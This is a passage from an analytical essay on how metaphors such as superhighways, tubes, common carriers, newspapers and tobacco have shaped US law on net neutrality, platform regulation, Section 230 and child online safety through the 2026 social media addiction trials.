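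*What Should We Call the Net?* (Lyman, 1999) listed superhighways, virtual communities and digital libraries as rival visions of the internet. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh later thought that hardly anyone still used the phrase "information superhighway", according to Outside the Beltway's *Whither ‘Information Superhighway’*. He wondered whether wireless access was the reason, because a network that is everywhere doesn't feel like a road.

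"Cyberspace", a word from William Gibson's science fiction, lasted longer in legal argument. *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith* (Cohen and Blavin, 2002) describes how judges and scholars used the superhighway, cyberspace and "real" space as metaphors, and argues that each metaphor shaped the questions they asked. If the internet is a place, people can ask who governs it. On the day Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, the activist John Perry Barlow published a declaration that governments had no authority in cyberspace.

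Comparing the internet to a place also suggested that it could be divided into zones. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with most of the result in *Reno* but saw the Act as an attempt to create "adult zones", according to Infoplease's *Reno v. ACLU (1997)*. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, and O'Connor thought adult zones would be lawful online once websites could reliably check ages, which most couldn't do in 1997. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority reasoned that states had long required proof of age in shops and could require it online.

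## Broadband and social media as common carriers

Section 230 gave online services the same protection telephone companies have from lawsuits over what they carry, but not the same duty to carry everything. Many Democrats have since tried to impose that duty on broadband providers, which connect homes and phones to the internet. In 2021, Republican legislators in Florida and Texas tried to impose it on the largest social media platforms.

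Common carriage had already spread from one business to another by analogy. Judges had long required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve all comers. Congress put similar duties on railways in 1887 and extended them to interstate telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 kept the telephone companies' duties and put the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in charge of them.

### Two categories

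The broadband dispute was about net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all lawful internet traffic equally, without blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC could require this only if broadband was legally a common carrier service.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines two kinds of communications service. A telecommunications service sells the public a way to send information of their choice without altering it. An information service offers the capability to store, process, retrieve or otherwise use information by way of telecommunications. Companies that provide telecommunications services are common carriers, so they must charge reasonable prices, connect with other networks and pay into a fund that supports telephone service everywhere. Providers of information services have none of these duties. In 2010 and 2014, a federal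 appeals court in Washington rejected attempts by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce equal treatment of internet traffic without first classing broadband as a telecommunications service.

The distinction suited the dial-up internet of 1996, when most customers bought the telephone line from one company and the online service from another. The FCC had made a similar distinction in 1980 between "basic" service, such as telephone calls, and "enhanced" service, which added computer processing. But cable companies soon began selling the wire and the internet access together, and in 2002 the FCC classified the whole package as an information service.

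### Pizza delivery at the Supreme Court

Brand X, a small California internet provider, wanted to sell its service over cable companies' wires, as it could over telephone lines. It challenged the 2002 ruling, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Everyone agreed that cable companies provided an information service, but they disputed whether the companies also "offered" the underlying transmission, which would make them common carriers.

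Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, compared cable companies to car dealers. A dealer offers cars, and it would be odd to say he also offers engines and chassis. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia compared them to a pizzeria. If its staff told a caller they didn't offer delivery but would bake a pizza and bring it to the house, the caller would think them either crazy or too clever by half. Scalia added that a pet shop offers puppies even if it sells them only with leashes.

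Thomas replied that a customer can pick up a pizza, or own a dog without a leash, but can't buy internet service without a connection. Scalia pointed out that customers could use a cable company's email over someone else's connection, so the two were sold together only because the company chose to. People with dial-up bought the line and the internet service separately, so Scalia expected them to see cable as supplying both.

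Scalia's comparison was closer to what customers were buying, since many of them used cable mainly to reach other companies' websites quickly. But Thomas didn't have to show that the car was the better comparison, because under the *Chevron* doctrine courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and "offer" could reasonably have either meaning. Thomas wrote that the law left the policy to the FCC, not to "warring analogies". Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the FCC had acted within its authority, "though perhaps just barely".

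The decision therefore left a later FCC free to adopt Scalia's view, as it did in 2015 at President Barack Obama's urging. When the new rules came before an appeals court, the Quello Center, a media policy institute at Michigan State University, defended them by quoting the pizza passage at length. The Benton Institute's *President Obama and Justice Scalia, United on Broadband as a Utility* noted how unusual it was for the two men to agree.

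### A series of tubes

Congress could have settled the question when it was rewriting telecommunications law in 2006. On 8 June the House voted 269 to 152 against an equal-treatment amendment from Edward Markey, who had urged his colleagues in 1995 to keep their options open on regulating the internet. The House then passed the telecommunications bill 321 to 101, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

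Republican Olympia Snowe of Maine and Democrat Byron Dorgan of North Dakota offered a similar amendment in the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have stopped providers from treating traffic differently because of its source, destination or owner, according to InternetNews' *Senate Panel Kills Net Neutrality*.

Ted Stevens of Alaska, the committee's Republican chairman, opposed the amendment on 28 June. He complained that an email from his staff had taken days to reach him because commercial traffic had delayed it. He described the internet to his colleagues this way, in the version that Reason's *Ooh, They Have the Internet on Computers Now* printed: "It's not a truck. It's a series of tubes." Public Knowledge, a group that supported the amendment, posted the audio online, and the phrase became a long-running joke.

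*Taking Stevens Seriously*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, restated Stevens's speech as a reasonable argument that the internet has limited capacity, a few companies wanted to send films over it, and providers needed to manage that traffic so that everyone else's could get through. Congestion was a real problem, but it delays data by moments, not days, so a faulty mail server probably held up Stevens's email.

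The tubes analogy was a good argument for letting providers manage traffic, but not for letting them charge particular websites for priority. A provider can relieve congestion by slowing all video equally, and a ban on discrimination by source, destination or owner would seem to allow that. But Verizon and AT&T planned to charge content companies for using their new fibre networks, according to InternetNews' *Net Neutrality Supporters Find Hope in Tie Vote*.

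Tubes and trucks do not suggest freedom from common carriage either. Congress had made interstate oil pipelines common carriers in 1906 and had regulated trucking companies as carriers from 1935. Stevens compared the internet to tubes and rejected the comparison to a truck, but he did not draw on the history of equal-treatment rules for either one.

The committee split 11 to 11, which defeated the amendment. All ten Democrats and Snowe voted for it, and the other 11 Republicans voted against, according to Free Press' *Fight for Internet Freedom Moves to Senate Floor* (2006). The committee then approved the bill by 15 to 7. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Google and Microsoft had lobbied for equal treatment, against network companies such as Verizon and Comcast. Party and lobbying explain the vote better than Stevens' remarks about tubes do.

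His bill contained a "Consumer Internet Bill of Rights" that would have let subscribers reach any lawful content and use any lawful application or device, but it would not have stopped providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

In *The Internet Is a Series of Analogies*, Horne and Sinnreich (2020) partly excuse Stevens, arguing that nearly all internet law relies on imperfect comparisons, even when experts write it. They also argue that the choice of comparison favours some users and businesses over others.

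### Toll booths in an experiment

Free Press, which supported net neutrality and campaigned for the Snowe-Dorgan amendment, warned that telephone and cable companies would turn the internet into "their private tollway". *Toll Booths on the Information Superhighway?* (Hartman, 2012) tested whether such language changes people's minds.

In the first experiment, 131 students at Stony Brook University read a one-page article on the dispute. It ended with a quotation from a congressman who supported net neutrality. In one version he said that telecommunications companies wanted to "set up toll booths", leaving some companies stuck in line while others used an express lane. In the other he spoke of fees and slower connections. The students then rated net neutrality legislation on four scales. Hartman combined these into a score that can be read as 0 to 100.

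On average, the toll booth analogy made no difference to support. It raised support by 21 points among students who scored lowest on a quiz about politics. Among those who scored highest, support was 12 points lower with the analogy than with the plain wording, though that difference was only marginally significant.

For the second experiment, research assistants recruited 141 adults online through their own contacts. A third group read the article without any quotation. Average support, adjusted for differences between the participants, was 61 with the toll booth quotation, 47 with the plain wording and 44 with no quotation. This time political knowledge made no clear difference. Participants found the toll booth argument clearer and more convincing, which statistically accounted for about three-quarters of its advantage.

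The 14-point gap is large, but the sample was small, and Hartman's standard error implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 27 points. The two texts also differed in more than the toll booth. In the metaphorical version, the companies wanted to "stand between" websites and their customers, while in the plain one they wanted to charge fees to "connect" them, which sounds much more helpful. Only 14 per cent of the adults had heard of net neutrality, so most had no opinion to defend, and none of them saw a competing analogy.

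### The supermarket

In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. It exempted broadband from most of the other rules for telephone companies, including price regulation. After Donald Trump became president, the commission's new Republican majority prepared to reverse the decision, and in November 2017 the House held an antitrust hearing on the subject.

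Darrell Issa, a California Republican, compared the internet to a Safeway supermarket that leases the displays at the ends of its aisles to soda companies, and to a magazine that charges advertisers more for the back cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloud?*. Both comparisons make paid priority look like ordinary business. They suit antitrust law, under which officials or competitors can sue over an abuse after it happens. The House Judiciary Committee handles antitrust, while the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the FCC.

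The supermarket comparison has some merit. Payments from suppliers can help keep prices down, and faster delivery matters more to a video call than to an email. But a shopper who dislikes one supermarket can usually go to another, while many American households had only one or two fast broadband providers. Broadband customers have also already chosen the website they want, whereas an end-of-aisle display is meant to tempt shoppers who haven't decided.

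The magazine comparison could have consequences well beyond antitrust law, because a magazine's editors have a constitutional right to choose what they print. In 2017 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued on related grounds that the FCC's rules violated the First Amendment. He compared broadband providers to cable television companies, which choose their channels.

The FCC repealed the rules that December. A draft of its order, the FCC's *Restoring Internet* (2017), began with the policy of an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", which Congress had kept from the Cox-Wyden amendment. The commission changed its mind again in 2024:

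| Year | FCC's category for broadband | President | Equal-treatment rules | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable only) | George W. Bush | None | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Barack Obama | Imposed | Appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Donald Trump | Repealed | Appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
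| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Joe Biden | Restored | Appeals court struck it down in 2025 |

FCC commissioners split along party lines in 2015, 2017 and 2024 when they voted on whether to regulate broadband as a common carrier. Control of the White House explains the three reversals better than technology does. Cables and routers hadn't changed enough in nine years to account for them, and the arguments for and against the telephone comparison were much the same each time.

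### The end of the reversals

In June 2024, two months after the FCC's last reversal, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so courts no longer had to defer to the FCC's reading of the law. On 2 January 2025, three Sixth Circuit judges held in *In re MCP No. 185* that broadband was an information service because providers give customers the "capability" to "retrieve" what Netflix or Facebook stores.

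The FCC objected that the same reasoning would make a telephone company an information service, since callers obtain information from the people they call. The judges answered that a telephone company only transmits what a speaker creates during the call, while an internet user retrieves stored data. When the FCC pointed to voicemail, they replied that an extra feature doesn't change the core service.

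This answer is incomplete, because callers had been listening to recorded messages for decades, including the dial-a-porn lines that Congress regulated through telephone law. A company at the other end of the line stored those recordings, much as Netflix stores films, and nobody thought this stopped the telephone company from being a common carrier.

The judges had better evidence in the 1996 Act itself. Section 230 covers any "information service" that provides access to the internet, which suggests that Congress already thought of internet access as an information service. The judges also cited the clause in Senator James Exon's indecency law under which the law was not meant to make online services common carriers. That clause is weaker evidence because it limits only the effect of its own section.

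The telephone category would have imposed other duties on providers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had supported the 2024 rules because they would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' locations without consent (EPIC, *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs*, 2025). The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August the public interest groups decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

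The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the FCC can't displace state laws in an area where it has no power to regulate. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, so providers may face several state rules even though they escaped a national one.

Congress could have ended the dispute at any time by moving broadband from one definition to the other, or by writing the rules directly. The Congressional Research Service lists bills from 2019 and 2020 that would have required basic net neutrality while denying the FCC power to treat broadband like the telephone. Other bills, including one from 2022, would have put broadband in the telephone category. The House passed a bill restoring the 2015 rules in April 2019, but the Senate never voted on it.

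Both sets of bills accepted some equal-treatment rules and differed mostly over how much further power the FCC should have over prices and business practices. While *Chevron* lasted, each party could also expect to get its preferred category by winning the next presidential election, which probably made compromise less attractive. Since the 2025 ruling, supporters of net neutrality have needed Congress, but providers have little reason to bargain.

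The telephone comparison describes broadband well. Customers choose whom to contact and expect the company to deliver the data unaltered. The comparison was less useful as a source of rules, because the FCC had to waive most of telephone law each time it applied the category to broadband. Supporters needed only a short list of bans, but the statute tied those bans to much broader powers, so providers had a reasonable objection even to rules they could have accepted.

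### The public square in Florida and Texas

Twitter and Facebook suspended President Trump's accounts in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Many Republicans already believed the platforms were biased against conservatives. On 2 February Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed daily fines for platforms that banned candidates for office.

In an April 2021 opinion about Trump's Twitter account, Justice Thomas suggested that legislators might treat platforms as common carriers. He had also written the *Brand X* opinion, which let cable companies avoid that status.

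Florida's SB 7072 became law in May. The legislature declared that platforms were the new public town square and "should be treated similarly to common carriers". Texas followed in September with HB 20, which declared that the largest platforms were common carriers because they dominated their market. The two laws imposed different duties:

| | Florida SB 7072 | Texas HB 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Over $100 million in yearly revenue, or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide | Over 50 million monthly users in the United States |
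| Main duties | Not to ban candidates; not to restrict larger news organisations because of their content; to apply published standards consistently | Not to remove, hide or demote posts because of their viewpoint |
| Explanations | Notice to the user, with detailed reasons | Notice, an appeal and regular public reports |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $250,000 a day; damages for some users | Court orders, but no damages |

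The main duties in Florida's law had little to do with common carriage. A telephone company must serve everyone equally and has no special obligation to politicians or newspapers. DeSantis had also proposed the fines two months before Thomas's opinion, so the opinion can't have been their source. The law exempted companies that owned a large theme park in the state, a category that included Disney, until legislators repealed the exemption in 2022 during a quarrel with the company. Together, these facts suggest that the comparison mostly justified rules the governor wanted for other reasons.

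The Texas duty was closer to a telephone company's, but platforms could still ban a whole subject as long as they treated every opinion on it alike. Neither law included the telephone companies' duty to connect with rivals. On social media, that duty would let people on one platform exchange messages with people on another, which would address the market dominance that Texas complained of.

The public square analogy also led to the viewpoint rule. In 2017 Justice Anthony Kennedy called social media "the modern public square", and in a real square the government may not silence speakers because of their opinions. But the First Amendment restricts governments, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that a private company doesn't take on the government's obligations merely by opening its property to speakers. A square also has no equivalent of a feed, because nobody there decides which speakers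 each passer-by hears first.

The best case for treating platforms as common carriers is that they invite almost everyone to join, and most people can't take their friends with them to a rival. Section 230 also gives them the protection from liability that carriers have. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2021 that a state could probably require platforms to host lawful posts, but not to recommend them.

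Opponents answered that platforms had never offered to carry everything. Users agree to rules when they join, and most of them want the company to remove spam, abuse and pornography. Platforms also rank posts, whereas telephone companies don't rank calls.

### Feeds and newspapers

Federal judges blocked the main parts of both laws before they took effect. In May 2022 one appeals court left most of the block on Florida's law in place, and that September another upheld the Texas law. Judge Andrew Oldham, who wrote the Texas opinion, reasoned that because Congress had said in Section 230 that platforms weren't the publishers of their users' posts, they couldn't claim a publisher's right to edit.

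In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws might cover, such as private messages and online marketplaces. Writing for a majority, Justice Elena Kagan explained why the appeals court in the Texas case was wrong about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page.

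Kagan relied on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. She reasoned that a platform also makes editorial choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Leaving out even a few posts shapes the feed, so it didn't matter that the platforms left most posts up. Texas wanted a better balance of opinions in the feed, but the First Amendment doesn't let a state impose its own idea of balance on a private speaker.

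The majority did not address whether platforms were common carriers, although both states had relied on that claim. Thomas, in a separate opinion, wanted courts to consider the question. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself, Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a platform handling billions of posts resembled a newspaper, and he called the majority's passage on feeds nonbinding. Kagan also left open how to treat a feed that merely follows what each user clicks on. The newspaper comparison is much weaker for such a feed, because no editor applies any standards.

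In 1995 a New York judge compared Prodigy to a newspaper to make it liable for its users' messages. In *Moody* the same comparison protected platforms from regulation, but it could still expose them to lawsuits. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned in *Anderson v. TikTok* that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, Section 230 didn't protect them. In February 2025 an appeals court in Virginia disagreed in a case against Facebook's owner. It treated ranking posts as part of a publisher's ordinary work, which Section 230 covers.

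The Texas case went back to a trial judge in November 2024 so that the parties could establish which services the law covers and how each one handles posts. The answer may differ even between services run by the same company. Facebook's feed ranks and removes posts, but Messenger mostly delivers what one person sends to another, as a telephone company does.

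## Social media as tobacco and as a defective product

Comparing a platform to a telephone company or a newspaper makes the debate about speech law, where the main issue is who may remove a post. From 2021, many members of Congress instead compared social media to cigarettes, cars and aircraft. These analogies treated platforms as dangerous products, for which the remedies include warning labels, minimum ages and lawsuits over design.

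### The Haugen hearing

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The newspaper's source, former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen, testified to a Senate consumer protection subcommittee on 5 October. The hearing transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), shows that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, made the tobacco comparison before Haugen spoke. As his state's attorney general, he had helped lead the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies. He recalled the discovery of files showing that the companies knew smoking caused cancer and had hidden their research. He said Facebook's documents were Big Tech's "Big Tobacco jaw-dropping moment of truth".

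Blumenthal was mainly comparing the companies' behavior, so his point could hold even if Instagram was nothing like a cigarette. Most of the remedies he listed fit that comparison. He wanted companies to disclose their research, outsiders to review their algorithms, and federal agencies to investigate whether Facebook had misled investors and the public. He also wanted to narrow Section 230, and he promoted the KIDS Act, which he and Edward Markey had first introduced in 2020. It would have banned features such as visible like counts on children's apps. He didn't ask for a label, a tax or a minimum age for buyers, the usual tools of tobacco control.

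Haugen reminded senators that the government had acted on tobacco, seat belts and opioids. Her most precise use of the tobacco comparison concerned filters. Outside scientists could test and disprove cigarette companies' claim that filtered cigarettes were safer, but nobody outside Facebook could test its feed, because only the company had the data. She compared regulating Facebook without that data to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. These comparisons supported her main requests, which were access to company data for independent researchers and a federal oversight body where former industry staff could work. She also wanted Section 230 to stop protecting companies' ranking decisions, because companies have far more control over their algorithms than over what users post.

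Blumenthal later raised the main difficulty himself when he asked what made Facebook's tactics similar, given that nicotine is physically addictive. Haugen answered that teenagers had told the company's researchers that Instagram made them feel bad and that they couldn't stop using it, and she mentioned "little hits" of dopamine. Her answer describes a habit that people regret, but it doesn't establish a dependence like a smoker's. Facebook had found that 5 to 6 per cent of 14-year-olds admitted both losing control of their use and suffering for it. Haugen thought the true share was much higher, which is plausible, but she had no figure for it.

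Some of the numbers at the hearing were weaker than they sounded. Haugen said that only about 10 per cent of smokers get lung cancer, while 20 per cent of Facebook's users could be facing serious mental health problems. But the 20 per cent were people who hadn't told the company that its service made their lives better. Ted Cruz of Texas said that 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram. The Journal had reported those figures as shares of only those teenagers who had suicidal thoughts.

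Haugen also told Rick Scott of Florida that she would raise the minimum age for social media to 16 or 18. She based this on data about problematic use, not on tobacco law, which already set the age at 21.

### Five chief executives

On 31 January 2024 the heads of Meta (Facebook's parent company), TikTok, Snap, X and Discord appeared before senators who were investigating the sexual exploitation of children. Parents in the audience held up photographs of children who had died. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Tech and the Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crisis* (2025) records several new product comparisons. These are the main ones from the two hearings:

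| Speaker | Comparison | What it was meant to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, 2021 | Tobacco companies that hid research | Disclosure, outside review of algorithms, narrower immunity |
| Haugen, 2021 | Filtered cigarettes; cars that regulators can't inspect | Access to data; a specialised regulator |
| Markey, 2021 | A child's first cigarette | The KIDS Act's ban on certain features |
| Lindsey Graham, 2024 | Cigarettes and guns | Repeal of Section 230 |
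| Amy Klobuchar, 2024 | A Boeing plane that lost a door in flight | Votes on stalled bills; lawsuits |
| Chris Coons, 2024 | An addictive or defective consumer product | Mandatory disclosure about content and algorithms |

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that a government could deal with a dangerous product by allowing lawsuits, passing consumer protection laws or creating a commission that could take away a licence. He said social media faced none of these. His comparison with guns undercut his point about lawsuits, because since 2005 Congress has shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. The committee's chairman, Richard Durbin, had just said that one other American industry had such immunity, and left the subject "for another day".

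Klobuchar's comparison also implied more regulation than she was asking for. Officials could ground Boeing's planes because the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers. None of the five child safety bills the committee had approved would create a similar agency. Graham and Elizabeth Warren had proposed one in 2023 that would license the largest platforms, but the proposal did not advance.

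Cigarettes were a poor match for the crimes under discussion. Graham described a South Carolina legislator's son who killed himself after a Nigerian gang tricked him into sending sexual photographs on Instagram and then blackmailed him. A cigarette harms the smoker without a criminal's involvement. A hotel or bar that fails to protect its guests from known criminals would have been a closer comparison, and victims can sue such businesses too.

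The companies preferred to give parents more control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed that app stores check ages and ask for parents' approval. But when Alex Padilla of California asked how many parents used the existing controls, Evan Spiegel of Snap estimated that 400,000 of Snapchat's 20 million American teenage users, or 2 per cent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Klobuchar said one mother had compared her own position to mopping the floor while the sink overflowed.

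### Warning labels

In June 2024 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, asked Congress to require a warning label on social media. He cited evidence that tobacco labels raise awareness and change behaviour, and he also compared the harm to that from unsafe cars, planes and food. A Surgeon General can't impose a label alone. Congress ordered the first cigarette warnings in 1965, but it didn't act on Murthy's request, and states wrote their own laws the next year:

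| State | Signed | Who sees the warning | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | June 2025, to apply from July 2026 | All users | Each time they open the service, until they acknowledge it or leave |
| California | October 2025, to apply from January 2027 | Users the platform hasn't reasonably determined to be adults | On first use each day, after three hours, and every further hour |
| New York | December 2025 | Young users | When they use features such as addictive feeds, autoplay or endless scrolling |

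Warning labels are the clearest case in which the tobacco comparison shaped a remedy. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy asked for a label by analogy with cigarettes, and the label laws followed. California's law quotes the Surgeon General as its authority. Members of Congress had often made the comparison since 2021 without producing a label, so it needed the backing of an official whose title was already on cigarette packets.

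The 1965 federal law on cigarette labels stopped states from requiring their own warnings on packets, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law also blocked some claims by smokers that companies had failed to warn them. A weak national label for social media could protect social media companies in the same way. State labels carry less of that risk because they don't displace other states' laws.

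Warning labels on social media also raise a constitutional problem that cigarette labels never raised in the same form. A government can usually require a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. In November 2025, however, a federal judge blocked as compelled speech a Colorado law that required platforms to show minors notices about the effects of social media. California's label seems worded to survive such a challenge. It reports what the Surgeon General has said, states that social media may benefit some young users, and describes social media only as "associated with" significant harm.

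### A drinking age for accounts

In November 2024, Australia's Parliament passed a law requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for companies and no penalty for children or parents. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and covered services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, compared it to the drinking age, arguing that a national standard still has value even though teenagers sometimes find a way to get alcohol.

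The comparison defended the law well against the objection that children would get round it, but was less helpful in designing the law. A bartender can see customers and only has to check those who look young, while a platform can't see anyone and has to estimate the age of every account holder. The law also covers only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in, and any parental controls tied to an account then no longer apply.

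In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies acted, but Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include many duplicate or unused accounts. It doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, or whether any of them feel better. The country's online safety regulator has arranged a longer evaluation with researchers at Stanford University.

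American states have also restricted children's use of social media. Florida's 2024 law bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A trial judge blocked it in 2025, but an appeals court let the state enforce it while the case continued. Companies in the United States can rely on a much stronger constitutional guarantee of free speech than Australia's, which protects only political communication.

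### The duty of care

Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the senior Republican at the Haugen hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its main provision was a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent and reduce foreseeable harms to minors, such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation.

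Supporters often compared this to the rules for cars and toys. But federal car rules mostly set measurable standards, such as how well a vehicle protects a dummy in a crash, and laboratories check toys for lead and small parts. Nobody has an equivalent test for a feed. Haugen made this point in 2021, when she said that regulators without data couldn't know that seat belts were possible. The general duty resembles British law more closely. British specialists Lorna Woods and William Perrin proposed a duty of care for platforms in 2018, modelled partly on employers' and landowners' duties to keep people safe, and their work influenced the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023.

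Critics objected that a platform's features, unlike a car's brakes, determine which messages people see. An official who disliked material about gender identity could claim that it made children anxious and that a careful platform would hide it. The sponsors revised the bill in February 2024. They tied the duty more closely to design features and took the power to enforce it away from state attorneys general, which persuaded several gay and transgender rights groups to drop their opposition. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, with Ron Wyden, a co-author of Section 230, voting against it.

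House Republican leaders never brought the bill to a vote before that Congress ended. Speaker Mike Johnson said he was worried about free speech, and the large platforms had lobbied against the bill. Only Snap and X had endorsed it at the January hearing. When House Republicans published their own version in December 2025, it left out the duty of care and would have displaced state laws on the same subject. Lobbying and the choices of a few House leaders explain the outcome better than any analogy does, since nearly every senator had accepted a design duty.

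### Narrowing Section 230

Congress amended Section 230 before most members took up the health comparisons. Backpage, a classified advertising website, carried many advertisements for sex, some of which offered children. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred a lawsuit by three girls whom traffickers had advertised on the site. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, called Backpage the world's top online brothel. The law enacted in April 2018 treated site owners like brothel keepers by making it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. It also let states prosecute, and victims sue, in some trafficking cases despite Section 230.

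The law achieved little of what its sponsors had promised. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing laws five days before President Trump signed the new one. By March 2021 prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case, according to Congress's auditors. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in a case against Reddit that victims could sue only if the website's own conduct amounted to trafficking, which is hard to prove. Meanwhile, Craigslist closed its personal ads, and sex workers said they had lost the sites they used to screen clients.

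Later proposals were broader. Graham and Blumenthal's EARN IT Act, first introduced in 2020, would remove immunity for claims about child sexual abuse material, and Durbin's STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that knowingly host it. The Judiciary Committee approved both unanimously in 2023, but neither got a full Senate vote in that Congress. In May 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House commerce committee proposed that Section 230 expire at the end of 2025, to force the companies to negotiate a replacement. Durbin and Graham introduced an expiry bill in December 2025, but the section was still in force at the end of the year. By that time senators discussing AI were citing the immunity as a mistake they shouldn't repeat.

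Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island gave the committee the best argument for a narrower change. Someone reported a video of a boy's sexual abuse to Twitter on 25 December 2019, and the boy and his parents later complained too. Twitter removed it on 30 January 2020, after federal agents intervened, and then used Section 230 to defeat the family's lawsuit. Liability after notice, which Congress had left out in 1996, would have covered this case. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 adopted a version of it without amending Section 230. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

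### The trials of 2026

While Congress debated immunity, lawyers found a way around it by suing over product design. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car going over 110 miles an hour, soon after one of them opened the filter. The court reasoned that the parents were accusing Snap of designing a dangerous product, not of publishing anyone's words. In late 2023 judges handling thousands of claims by young people, parents and schools let many of the claims go ahead on similar grounds.

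Graham told Zuckerberg in January 2024 that the families in the room couldn't sue. Zuckerberg answered, "I think that they can sue us," and he was closer to the truth, at least for claims about design.

The first of the California cases, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' services as a child, went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages. According to the Associated Press (2026), the jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in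 appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

The California judge dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 because she thought a social media service didn't fit that category, but she allowed ordinary negligence claims, so the jury didn't find that Instagram was a defective product. The comparison with products still helped by directing attention to endless scrolling, notifications and autoplay rather than particular posts. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) likewise describes a verdict based on how the companies designed their services.

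The companies' best argument on appeal is that design can't be neatly separated from content. An endless feed of blank pages would hook nobody, so a claim about scrolling may be a claim about the posts, which Section 230 and the First Amendment protect. The plaintiffs can reply that a feature such as a 3 a.m. notification may be harmful whatever the posts contain. The appeal matters much more than the $6 million because many other cases depend on the same distinction.

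Another jury, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million that March for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about the dangers to children on its platforms. This case came closest to Blumenthal's original comparison because a state attorney general sued a company over what it knew and didn't tell people, much as the states had sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s.

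### How well the tobacco comparison holds

Defenders of the comparison have their strongest evidence on concealment. In a November 2025 court filing, school districts described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta ended the project, and an employee warned that keeping quiet would look like the tobacco companies' behaviour. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Either way, people inside the company had thought of the comparison before Haugen's hearing.

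The tobacco comparison is weaker on dose. Smoking even one cigarette a day is dangerous, and smoking more raises the risk. For social media, researchers often find the worst outcomes among the heaviest users and little difference among the rest. Jon Ossoff of Georgia told Zuckerberg about the Surgeon General's 2023 report, which cited a study finding that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. California's warning label reappears after three hours. But hours are a crude measure, since messaging a friend and watching videos about self-harm count equally. A 2025 JAMA study of about 4,300 American children found that compulsive use predicted suicidal behaviour, but total screen time at the start of the study didn't.

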